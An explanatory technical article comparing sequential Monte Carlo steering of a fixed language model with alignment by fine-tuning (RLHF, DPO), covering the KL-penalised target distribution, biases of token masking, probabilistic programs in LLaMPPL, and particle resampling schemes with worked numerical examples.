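# Steering a fixed language model with sequential Monte Carlo, compared with alignment by fine-tuning

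## Fine-tuning and sampling as two routes to the same distribution

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) steering controls what a language model writes without changing the model. A sampler grows many partial answers in parallel, scores them as they lengthen, discards weak ones and copies strong ones. The surviving answers approximately follow a distribution that the user chose in advance. Fine-tuning, the more familiar method, trains the model further on examples or human judgements until its ordinary output behaves as wanted. For the usual form of reinforcement learning on language models, both methods aim at the same distribution, which raises the question of whether sampling could replace fine-tuning.

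SMC is much older than language models. Gordon, Salmond and Smith published the bootstrap filter in 1993 to estimate the hidden state of a changing system from noisy measurements. Each "particle" was one guess at that state, hence the name particle filtering. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, still describe the bootstrap filter as the most standard SMC method. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, adapted SMC to text and called the result SMC steering.

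### Tokens, answers and base models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. That is the next-token distribution. The program running the model draws a token from it, appends the token to the text, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the answer. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the probability of a whole answer x is a product:

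p₀(x) = p₀(x₁) × p₀(x₂ | x₁) × p₀(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

So a language model is a probability distribution over complete answers, and its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, determine that distribution.

The base model, written p₀, is the model whose weights stay fixed during steering. It may come straight from pretraining, where a developer trains a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, or a developer may have already tuned it to follow instructions. Many demonstrations of steering "without fine-tuning" start from a model that somebody else has fine-tuned.

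### How fine-tuning changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but applied to better text.

Good answers are expensive to write. People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. It normally begins with a supervised model, which generates pairs of answers for annotators to judge. The developer then trains a reward model r, often a copy of the supervised model with an added layer that outputs a single number. A common choice, the Bradley–Terry model, links rewards to choices:

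P(annotator prefers x to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability of either choice. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

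When software can check an answer, as it can for many mathematics problems, a verifier that returns 1 or 0 can replace the reward model. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this a standard approach to improving reasoning and names Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, as the dominant algorithm.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Fine-tuning a model only to maximise reward would make it write only the top-scoring answer, or the few answers tied for the top. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability left on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward.

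RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With q for the distribution of the model in training, the objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p₀(x) )

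The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p₀) is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under q to its probability under p₀, averaged over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under p₀. KL(p₀ ‖ q) generally has a different value.

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from p₀. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. They use the penalty to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety.

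This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Divide by β and gather everything under one average:

J(q) / β = −E_q[ log( q(x) / (p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ) ]

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

σ(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Putting Z · σ(x) back in place of the denominator gives

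J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ σ)

Since log Z does not depend on q and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is at most β · log Z, and only q = σ reaches that maximum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) presents the same identity as a shortfall, in which a trained model scores below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from σ.

In SMC terms, σ is the target distribution and exp(r(x)/β) is the potential, a non-negative score for an answer. The normalising constant Z is the average potential under the base model.

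A case with two answers shows the formula at work. The base model writes answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. Set β to 1, and let the rewards be 0 for A and log 9, about 2.2, for B, so that the potentials are 1 and 9. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for B. Their sum is Z = 1.8, and dividing by it leaves 0.5 for each answer. B is much the better answer by the reward, and the optimum still produces A half the time, because the base model favoured A so heavily. The objective does prefer this even split to the obvious alternatives:

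| Distribution (A, B) | Average reward | KL from base model | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Target (0.5, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Always B (0, 1) | 2.2 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

Halving β with the same rewards changes the potentials to 1 and 81 and raises B's share to 0.9. Doubling β to 2 changes them to 1 and 3 and lowers B's share to 0.25. A smaller β therefore means a stronger pull towards reward. Here β always divides the reward, but Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the potential as exp(βr). Their β is the reciprocal of this one, so a larger value means a stronger pull.

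When a verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1, shrinking β towards zero drives the probability of incorrect answers towards zero without changing the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. The paper's toy example has five answers with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model assigns those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

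Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same solution to express the reward as r(x) = β · log(σ(x)/p₀(x)) + β · log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so log Z cancels when this expression is substituted into it. An annotator's predicted preference for x over y then depends only on how much the trained model has raised the probability of x, relative to p₀, compared with that of y. The developer can therefore fit the network to recorded preferences with an ordinary classification loss, without using a separate reward model or generating answers during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which is then used to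 train the language model, whereas DPO uses them to train the language model directly.

### The target as a posterior

The formula for σ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the potential as the evidence, and σ as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the problem as actual Bayesian inference. Statisticians who cannot compute a posterior exactly have two broad options. One is variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one nearest the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does this, and each setting of the network's weights gives one member of the family. The other option is to draw samples from the posterior without fitting anything. The simplest way is rejection sampling, which generates complete answers and discards them until one is acceptable. SMC is also a sampling method, but it wastes less computation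 because it can abandon an answer halfway.

Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore trains a network once to approximate a posterior that a sampler can instead approximate separately for each prompt.

Korbak and colleagues think the greater benefit of this view is that it separates two kinds of failure, specifying the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. Better sampling helps only with the second. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) trace the loss of variety after reinforcement learning to the objective itself, whatever algorithm optimises it. With a small β such as 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce that narrowness.

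The equivalence also does not cover all fine-tuning. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning drops the KL penalty, and without it there is no σ for the training to approximate. Even when developers keep the penalty, it often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). There is no particular reason to expect a model stopped early to match σ.

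Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the target distribution to the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This penalises the model for giving no probability to text that has probability under the target. The target is the training data, which may contain text that p₀ almost never writes, whereas a sampler aimed at σ can only reweight what the base model already produces. The case for replacing fine-tuning with sampling is therefore strongest for the reinforcement-learning stage and weakest for teaching a model something new.

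### Where the routes part

Fine-tuning does most of its computation before anyone uses the model. Afterwards each answer takes one ordinary generation, and a single new set of weights covers every prompt. SMC steering does its computation on every prompt, because it must grow and score several particles to return one answer. It requires storing the unchanged base model, the definition of the potential and, often, a small trained network that predicts how a partial answer will turn out. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, observe that developers may have to repeat fine-tuning for new applications, user groups or safety rules, whereas a sampler needs a new potential (and perhaps a new predictor).

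Neither route reaches σ exactly. Training falls short because a network of limited flexibility usually cannot represent the target, so the objective ranks imperfect approximations instead. Dymetman compares two of them in the five-answer example. A faithful candidate puts 0.93 of its probability on valid answers and spreads it almost exactly as the filtered model does. A lopsided candidate puts 0.98 on valid answers, but 0.88 of that is on a single answer. For small β (below about 0.06 with these numbers), the objective ranks the lopsided candidate higher because five extra percentage points of validity outweigh the lost variety. Lowering β to get closer to full correctness can therefore move a real network away from the filtered model.

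Sampling falls short for other reasons. To draw the next token exactly as σ would, a program would have to sum over every possible continuation, which is intractable, as Chittepu and colleagues note. An SMC sampler instead uses estimates and a finite number of particles. Hwang and colleagues note that the weighted particles converge to the target as their number grows without bound. This result gives no definite guarantee for fifteen particles, though adding compute moves the result in the right direction.

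Zhao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning and guided sampling each fell from the same target distributions. In one task, a small story-writing model had to produce toxic stories, a proxy for finding rare bad behaviour. A PPO-trained model had a KL(q ‖ σ), the divergence that PPO minimises, of 0.98 and a KL(σ ‖ q) of 1.32. Sampling from the base model with guidance from a learned predictor, before any resampling of particles, gave 1.11 and 1.07. On a task of writing one-star reviews, the guided samples were closer to the target in both directions, at 0.55 and 0.47 against 1.04 and 0.87 for PPO. The models were tiny and the texts short, so these results are limited evidence about modern assistants. They do show that neither method is always closer to the target, and that which one is closer can depend on the direction of the divergence.

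Hwang and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents, language models that act over many steps. On SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, their SMC method with 25 parallel attempts scored higher than GRPO training of the same 3-billion-parameter model. All their SMC experiments ran on two desktop graphics cards, while GRPO needed eight data-centre ones. The method also works on models available to outsiders only through a paid API, where only the owner can run reinforcement learning on the weights.

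Posterior sampling accounts for only part of this gain, because the experimenters also kept the highest-reward attempt from each batch. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark, a single attempt scored 0.013, the best of fifteen independent attempts 0.311, and the SMC method 0.347. Most of the gain therefore came from making many attempts and selecting the best. On a crafting game with the stronger GPT-5.1, the best of fifteen independent attempts scored 0.889 and the SMC method 0.790, apparently because the sampler pruned attempts that would have succeeded. Hwang and colleagues offer the method for cases where GRPO is impossible and do not intend it as a replacement.

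### Four standards of comparison

A shared target leaves open which route serves better in practice, and that depends on reliability, verifiability, drift and cost.

Reliability is how often the answers show the stated behaviour, on difficult prompts as well as easy ones. Lew and colleagues used SMC partly because language models still violate instructions in their prompts after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Verifiability is whether anyone can check how close the output is to the target. In both routes, p₀, r and β define the target explicitly, but measuring the distance to it requires estimating Z, which is hard to compute.

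Drift is a change in behaviour beyond the one the developer intended. Keeping the weights fixed prevents some forms of drift, but a sampler can still alter the output in unintended ways. Fine-tuning requires training, data and hardware, while sampling adds compute and waiting time to each answer, so the balance between them depends heavily on how many answers the system must give before its requirements change.

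## Stating the desired behaviour as a program

In SMC steering, the developer expresses the desired behaviour by writing the potential. The sampler then targets the distribution defined by the potential and the base model, even if the developer intended a different one.

### Turning a wish into a score

A rule that an answer either keeps or breaks becomes a hard constraint, which scores the answer 1 or 0. The target is then a filtered model like the one for correct answers. Rejection sampling reaches the same target, but Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that it needs 1/Z attempts on average for each success. If one answer in ten thousand keeps the rule, that means an average of ten thousand attempts.

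Other requirements can be met to varying degrees. Suppose a company wants artificial one-star reviews to test its moderation software. A classifier's estimate of the probability of one star can serve directly as the potential. If one review scores 0.9 and another 0.6, the target multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.5. Raising the scores to the fifth power increases that factor to 7.6. The fifth power of the score is again the exponentiated reward exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 0.2.

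When there are several desired properties, the product of their potentials, written Φ(x), replaces the single potential in the target. If any potential is zero for an answer, that answer has zero probability. Multiplying exponentiated rewards is the same as adding the rewards, so two classifiers that respond to the same feature count it twice. Hard rules can make valid answers very rare. If two independent rules each hold for one answer in ten, both hold for one in a hundred. If two rules contradict each other, Z is zero and no target distribution exists.

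Almost any software can supply the scores. For generated code, Loula and colleagues list type checkers, test runs, simulators and critiques by another language model.

### Programs that call a language model

*LLaMPPL* is a research prototype for writing such specifications in Python. Lew and colleagues built it for what they call language model probabilistic programs, which mix ordinary code with random draws from a language model and with conditions on the outcome. The user writes a method named `step` that extends one partial answer, and the library runs it for every particle. Three statements matter most:

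- `sample(dist)` draws a value, usually the next token, from a distribution.
- `condition(test)` requires a true-or-false test to come out true.
- `observe(dist, value)` multiplies the particle's score by the probability that the distribution gives to a stated value. The effect on the target is the same as drawing a value and keeping only the runs that happened to produce the stated one, but no runs go to waste.

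One of their examples is the rule that no word may have more than five letters. A simplified program for it takes a few lines:

```python
class ShortWords(Model):
    def step(self):
        token = self.sample(self.transformer(prompt + self.s))
        if token == end_of_answer:
            self.finish()
        else:
            self.s += token
            self.condition(longest_word(self.s) <= 5)
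```

Here `self.s` is the answer so far, `self.transformer` returns the base model's next-token distribution, and `longest_word` stands for an ordinary function that counts the letters in the longest word.

For the prompt "The Fed says" (the Fed is the US central bank), a partial answer ending in "fixed mortg" passes the test because "mortg" has five letters. If the next token is "age", the word has eight letters, so the test fails and the particle's score drops to zero. A partial answer ending in "debt" has many natural continuations and is far more likely to survive. The program contains nothing about finance, grammar or style, which all come from the base model.

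Each such program defines what Lew and colleagues call a Feynman–Kac Transformer model, after a set of formulae for random processes reweighted by scores. It consists of a starting text s₀ and, for each step t, a kernel M_t and a potential G_t. The kernel M_t(s_t | s_{t−1}) is the probability that the step turns the text s_{t−1} into s_t. The potential G_t(s_{t−1}, s_t) is a non-negative score for that change. Running the kernels alone until the answer ends, after T steps, produces text without regard to the scores. The target reweights this text:

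σ(s) = E_M[ G₁ · G₂ · … · G_T · 1(S_T = s) ] / E_M[ G₁ · G₂ · … · G_T ]

E_M is the average over runs of the kernels, S_T is the finished text of a run, and 1(S_T = s) equals 1 if that text is s and 0 otherwise. The denominator is Z.

M_t is what `step` does without its `condition` and `observe` statements. G_t is the product of a 1 or 0 for each `condition` and a probability for each `observe`. In the five-letter program, M_t appends a token from the base model, and G_t is 1 until a word grows too long, when it becomes 0.

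Kernels and potentials can also change from step to step. Lew and colleagues fill the blanks in a template that begins "To tell the truth, every ___ he ___". Each step generates a filling of random length and appends the next fixed fragment, and the potential measures how probable that fragment is after the filling. The random draw of the length halves a filling's chance with each extra token, so the potential includes a factor that cancels this. Without that factor, the target would favour shorter fillings.

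### Why masking gives the wrong distribution

Token masking, also called locally constrained decoding, is a simpler and very common way to enforce a rule. Before each draw, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It needs only one partial answer and no weights, but the text it produces does not follow the target distribution.

When Lew and colleagues enforced the five-letter rule by masking tokens, the Fed prompt led to endings such as "a 30-yr fixed mortg..." and "US infl- ation is back". The mask allowed "mortg" because it had five letters, but then blocked "age", which left no natural way to continue. SMC steering produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month", followed by two fluent questions. The ending "mortg..." obeys the five-letter rule, so the target distribution gives it some probability, but only a little, because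 the base model seldom stops partway through a word.

A two-token example makes the error exact. The first token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. A rule allows only certain endings, and the base model writes an allowed ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The chance of a valid answer is

Z = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Answers that begin with A contribute 0.08 of this total, so A should begin 0.08/0.26, or 31%, of valid answers. With masking, A begins 80% of them. The mask allows both letters at the first token because each can lead to an allowed ending. At the second token, it removes the forbidden endings and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones to total one, whether they totalled 0.1 (after A) or 0.9 (after B). Masking therefore doesn't account for A being less likely than B to lead to a valid answer.

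| First token | Base probability | Chance of an allowed ending | Share under masking | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Giving each particle a weight corrects the distortion caused by masking. Lew and colleagues give a second Feynman–Kac model for the same rule, in which the kernel draws only from allowed tokens and the potential is the total probability that those tokens had before rescaling. In the example, this potential is 1 at the first token, then 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The weighted shares are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, and dividing by their sum restores 31% and 69%. The potential is an importance weight, the ratio of a token's probability under the original kernel to its probability under the masked one. LLaMPPL applies such a ratio whenever the user gives a `sample` statement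 a separate proposal. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses the same correction in its sampling-based comparisons, so that rescaling does not favour a token that leads into improbable text.

Both models have the same target, but without the mask, an average of 74% of the particles are eliminated at the second token. With the mask, all of them remain, with unequal weights.

Masking can also fail when the output length is limited. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues give the example of a model that must call another program by writing a message in JSON, a common data format. One more opening brace is legal at every step, so a masked model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens, which leaves the message invalid. Their improved mask forbids any token after which no valid ending would fit into the remaining length. This guarantees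 a valid message, but the mask still ignores how probable the endings are, so it would leave A at 0.8 in the earlier example. Dang and colleagues therefore use the mask as a proposal inside SMC, where the weights correct the bias.

The size of the distortion depends on the task. Loula and colleagues found that correcting it improved accuracy only modestly on code-like tasks, and they suggest that masking does more damage in ordinary prose.

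Searching for the single most probable answer also fails to produce the desired behaviour. In Lew and colleagues' example, a wide search for the most likely continuation of "The Fed says" returned only the word "no", which has a log probability of −11.74, or about one chance in 125,000. Longer continuations are far more probable as a group, but there are so many of them that each one is less likely than "no".

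### Cheap and expensive checks

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, before each draw. A grammar parser can do this quickly, but running a program or simulating a plan for every candidate token would take far too long.

Loula and colleagues therefore split the potentials in two. The efficient ones, Φ_eff, shape the proposal, so that no particle takes a token they rule out. The expensive ones, Φ_exp, score only the text that a particle has actually produced, and they enter through its weight. After each token, the weight changes as follows:

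w ← w · L_eff · Φ_exp(new text) / Φ_exp(old text)

For a grammar, L_eff is the total probability that the allowed tokens had before rescaling, as in the corrected A/B example. The ratio replaces the old score with the new one, so the earlier scores cancel and only the score of the finished answer remains. Scores for partial answers affect which particles survive but not the target.

They built potentials of both kinds for four tasks:

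| Task | Cheap check, in the proposal | Expensive check, in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries in SQL | SQL grammar | Whether each column belongs to a table in the query |
| Data-science code in Python | None | Whether the code so far runs on a test case without errors |
| Goals for planning software | Grammar of the planning language | Whether a simulated plan ends in a state that fits the goal |
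| Molecules in a text notation | Grammar of the notation | A validator for partial molecules |

The scheme requires that a partial answer score zero only if every completion of it would also score zero. A check that rejects any Python that doesn't parse could break this rule, because the sampler would discard good programs whose current line is unfinished. The Python check in the table avoids this by cutting the text back to its last complete statement before running it.

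*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses softer guidance for partial answers. It steers small instruction-tuned models to use constructions that a learner of English is practising, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. A function that takes little compute runs at every step and reduces a penalty once "enjoy" appears. A strict function runs once, parsing the finished text to confirm that the verb takes the -ing form. Another potential restricts the text to words that a beginner knows.

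Writing these checks by hand for the 1,222 grammar skills in the catalogue they use would be slow, so McCurdy and colleagues had a large frontier model write further potentials, test each one by steering a smaller model with it, and revise any that failed. Teachers can read and correct the resulting programs, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights contain no comparable text.

### Combining prompts and models

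An `observe` statement can also make one prompt judge the output of another:

```python
token = self.sample(self.transformer(prompt_1 + self.s))
self.observe(self.transformer(prompt_2 + self.s), token)
self.s += token
```

Lew and colleagues use the term prompt intersection for the task of generating an answer that is likely under two different prompts. The model draws each token under the first prompt, and the program multiplies the particle's score by that token's probability under the second. Over a whole answer, these factors multiply to the answer's probability under the second prompt, so the target distribution favours answers that are likely under both.

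Combining the prompts one token at a time, without weights, fails in the same way as masking. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions in two ways. Multiplying the two next-token distributions and rescaling at each step put too much probability on "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". They then compared both sets of scores with the completions' scores under the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-completion scores and 0.09 for the step-by-step scores.

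Chan and colleagues extend the idea to ensembles of different models. A function f combines the probabilities that K models give to an answer, and Z rescales the result:

σ(x) = f(p₁(x), …, p_K(x)) / Z

This fits the earlier definition of a target, with p₁ as the base model and f/p₁ as the potential, provided that p₁ gives nonzero probability to every answer that f does.

The choice of f determines how the ensemble ranks answers on which the models disagree. An average can rank an answer highly because one model gives it a high probability, while a product or minimum favours answers that all the models consider reasonably probable. Suppose two models give answer X probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and both give answer Y 0.1. Averaging ranks X first, by 0.255 to 0.1. Y ranks first under the product, by 0.01 to 0.005, and under the minimum, by 0.1 to 0.01.

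An equal-weight average of the models cannot beat the better one in expected accuracy, because its expected accuracy is exactly the mean of theirs. Taking the product or minimum of their probabilities can beat the better model, and generally did in Chan and colleagues' experiments, except on a multiple-choice test. Neither method helps where the models make the same mistake, because their agreement strengthens the mistake.

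Models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities are not directly comparable. For these ensembles, the sampler works on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It first converts each model's predictions into approximate next-byte probabilities.

### Wishes that resist code

A rule that code can check completely may still cover only part of what the user wants. A parser can establish that a query is valid SQL, but not that it answers the user's question. Even with both SQL checks, Loula and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model put only 62% of its probability on queries that returned the right result. A demonstration of their library, *GenLM Control*, specifies a book record with a title, a genre and a page count between 1 and 2,000. One sample output gives *The Great Gatsby* 178 pages, but the specification would also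 accept 1,999.

A program can check other requirements only in part. Lew and colleagues mention the instruction "Do not reveal this prompt". A program can forbid any long verbatim copy of the prompt, but a paraphrase or translation would pass. McCurdy and colleagues' catalogue of grammar skills includes using "but" to add an unexpected contrast. A program can easily find the word, but they note that human evaluators may disagree about whether a contrast is unexpected.

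There is no parser for "harmless", so the developer needs a learned judge. The code can still be short, since one `observe` statement can multiply the particle's score by the probability that a second model outputs "yes" when prompted to judge whether the text is harmless. But what counts as harmless then depends on the judge's weights, which nobody can read the way they can read the five-letter rule, and the judge's errors become part of the target. "Honest" is even harder to specify, because it depends on whether the speaker believes the sentence, and a score computed from the text alone can't capture that.

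The comparison with fine-tuning therefore depends on the kind of behaviour desired. Lew and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically cannot handle hard constraints. The softmax gives every token some probability, so training can make a violation rare but not impossible, whereas a potential of zero excludes it from the target distribution. A sampler with few particles may still fail to find a valid answer, but the program can detect this because every weight is then zero. If the desired behaviour needs a learned judge, SMC steering removes only the reinforcement-learning stage. Someone must still collect preferences and train the judge, whereas DPO needs only the preferences.

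## Running the particle filter

Once a program defines the potential, a sampler has to draw answers from the target. For a hard constraint, rejection sampling samples the target exactly, but it discards every invalid answer. In the earlier A/B example, where Z is 0.26, it needs just under four attempts per valid answer on average.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every answer and gives it a weight. The sampler draws N complete answers from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is able to produce every answer the target allows. Each answer then receives the weight

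w(x) = p₀(x) · Φ(x) / q(x)

An answer's weight is large when the answer is more probable under the target than under the proposal. Dividing the weight by the sum of all N weights gives the answer's estimated share of the target, and the average weight estimates Z. The same calculations apply to graded potentials.

Importance sampling works less well for longer answers because each weight is a product over many tokens, so the weights become more unequal as answers grow. Suppose a longer answer included five choices between A and B, with a factor of 0.1 for each A and 0.9 for each B. An answer with one more B than another would have nine times its weight, and one with three more would have 729 times. Soon one or two answers hold almost all the weight, and the others hardly affect the estimate. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) calls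 this particle degeneracy. Importance sampling also spends computation on finishing answers that their first few tokens have already ruined.

### Extend, reweight, resample

SMC computes the same weights while the answers are still growing, and uses them to decide which partial answers to continue:

1. Start N particles as empty answers, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by drawing its next token from the proposal.
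3. Multiply each particle's weight by the incremental weight given below.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. Draw N particles with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and give every copy the average of the old weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the particles have ended. A finished particle stops growing, but step 4 can still copy or drop it.
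6. Return one answer, drawn with probability proportional to the final weights.

The incremental weight for the token x_t, added to the text x_{<t}, is

[ p₀(x_t | x_{<t}) / q(x_t | x_{<t}) ] · [ Φ(x_{≤t}) / Φ(x_{<t}) ]

The first ratio corrects for drawing from the proposal, and the second updates the score. With a masked proposal, the first ratio is the factor L_eff from the earlier weight rule. If the proposal is the base model, the first ratio is 1 and the algorithm is the bootstrap filter.

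Step 4 needs a measure of unevenness, and the usual one is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle holds everything.

Giving the copies the average weight, instead of resetting their weights to 1, preserves the estimate of Z. Lew and colleagues' algorithm returns this estimate along with the weighted particles. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many runs, and later helps to check how close the sampler came to its target.

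Loula and colleagues measured the effect of resampling (step 4) by running ten particles with and without it, keeping the proposals and weights the same. Resampling raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.42 on planning goals and from 0.35 to 0.41 on data-science code. It also raised the drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.40 to 0.58, but made no real difference on SQL queries.

### A run with ten particles

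In the A/B example, the base model starts 80% of its answers with A, so a typical set of ten particles has eight A's and two B's. After a masked second token, each A has a weight of 0.1 and each B a weight of 0.9.

| | Starting with A | Starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total weight | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Weighted share | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Expected copies of each particle | 0.38 | 3.46 |
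| Expected copies in total | 3.1 | 6.9 |

The weighted shares match the target. The estimate of Z is the average weight, 2.6/10 = 0.26, which is also correct. The effective sample size is

ESS = 2.6² / (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) = 6.76 / 1.70 ≈ 4

The ten particles are equivalent to about four equally weighted ones, so a sampler that resamples when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below N/2 would resample now. A typical result is three A's and seven B's, each with a weight of 0.26. The estimate of Z stays at 0.26 and the ESS rises to 10.

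Resampling has made the current estimate slightly worse by changing the share of A from 0.31 to 0.30. If answers ended here, it would be better to skip resampling and draw from the weights directly. Resampling helps when the text continues, because seven of the next ten extensions go to B. Without it, eight of the ten would go to particles that together hold less than a third of the weight.

The example assumed a typical start, but with ten particles there is an 11% chance that none begins with B. The sampler would then estimate the share of A at 100% and Z at 0.1. All the weights would be equal, so the ESS would be 10, the maximum.

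### Choosing the settings

Resampling can only copy openings that some particle has already drawn, which is the main reason to use a larger N. With 30 particles, the chance that none of them draws B falls to about one in 800. A better proposal also helps. Lew and colleagues compared two proposals for intersecting a pair of prompts, and the one that drew tokens using both prompts was more accurate than the one that used only the first. Experiments with language models commonly use 5 to 50 particles. In three of their four tasks, Loula and colleagues found that SMC did at least as well as importance sampling with ten times as many particles.

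The ESS threshold determines how readily the sampler resamples. A high threshold moves computation to promising particles sooner, but each resampling adds random error and permanently removes some partial answers. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example. Hwang and colleagues got better results by resampling at fixed steps than by using an ESS threshold. With five parallel attempts on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resampling once, at step 6 of 10, scored 0.454, compared with 0.435 for a threshold of 0.9N and 0.387 for 0.1N. However, they had to tune the step for each task, and resampling more often sometimes lowered the score.

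Multinomial resampling, the scheme in step 4, makes N independent draws. It is simple but noisy, and in the ten-particle run it eliminates every A about one time in forty. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end along a line and picks the particles at N equally spaced points, all shifted by the same random offset. If the A's lie side by side on the line, this always keeps three or four of them. According to *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, systematic resampling is not theoretically guaranteed to have lower variance than multinomial resampling, as two related schemes are, but it is the easiest to implement and gives comparable results in practice.

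To avoid duplicates, Lew and colleagues' sampler makes K clones of each unfinished particle, extends each clone separately, and then cuts the enlarged set back to N without choosing any clone twice. It keeps the heaviest clones with their own weights, then samples the remaining places from the other clones and gives those it selects a common weight. Several clones can still draw the same token by chance, and the sampler must score K times as many extensions at each step.

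Chopthin, an existing resampling scheme that Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) applied to language models in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights instead of making them all equal. It splits heavy particles into several copies, leaves middling ones alone, and removes some of the light ones at random, raising the weights of the light ones it keeps. With the paper's limit of about 5.8, each A in the ten-particle run would be kept with probability 0.71, compared with 0.38 under systematic resampling. On average, 5.6 A's and 4.4 B's would remain. Each B would have roughly three times the weight of an A, so the weighted share of A would still average 31%.

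Ahmadi and colleagues compared chopthin with systematic resampling on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, using 32 particles and a threshold of N/2. In 13 of them, the final set of particles contained a correct answer more often with chopthin. Much of this advantage disappeared when the answer was a weighted draw from that set, with chopthin raising accuracy in seven combinations, lowering it in six and leaving it unchanged in two. A vote among the distinct answers worked better, with chopthin raising accuracy in nine combinations and lowering it in four, but an answer chosen by vote is no longer a sample from the target distribution.

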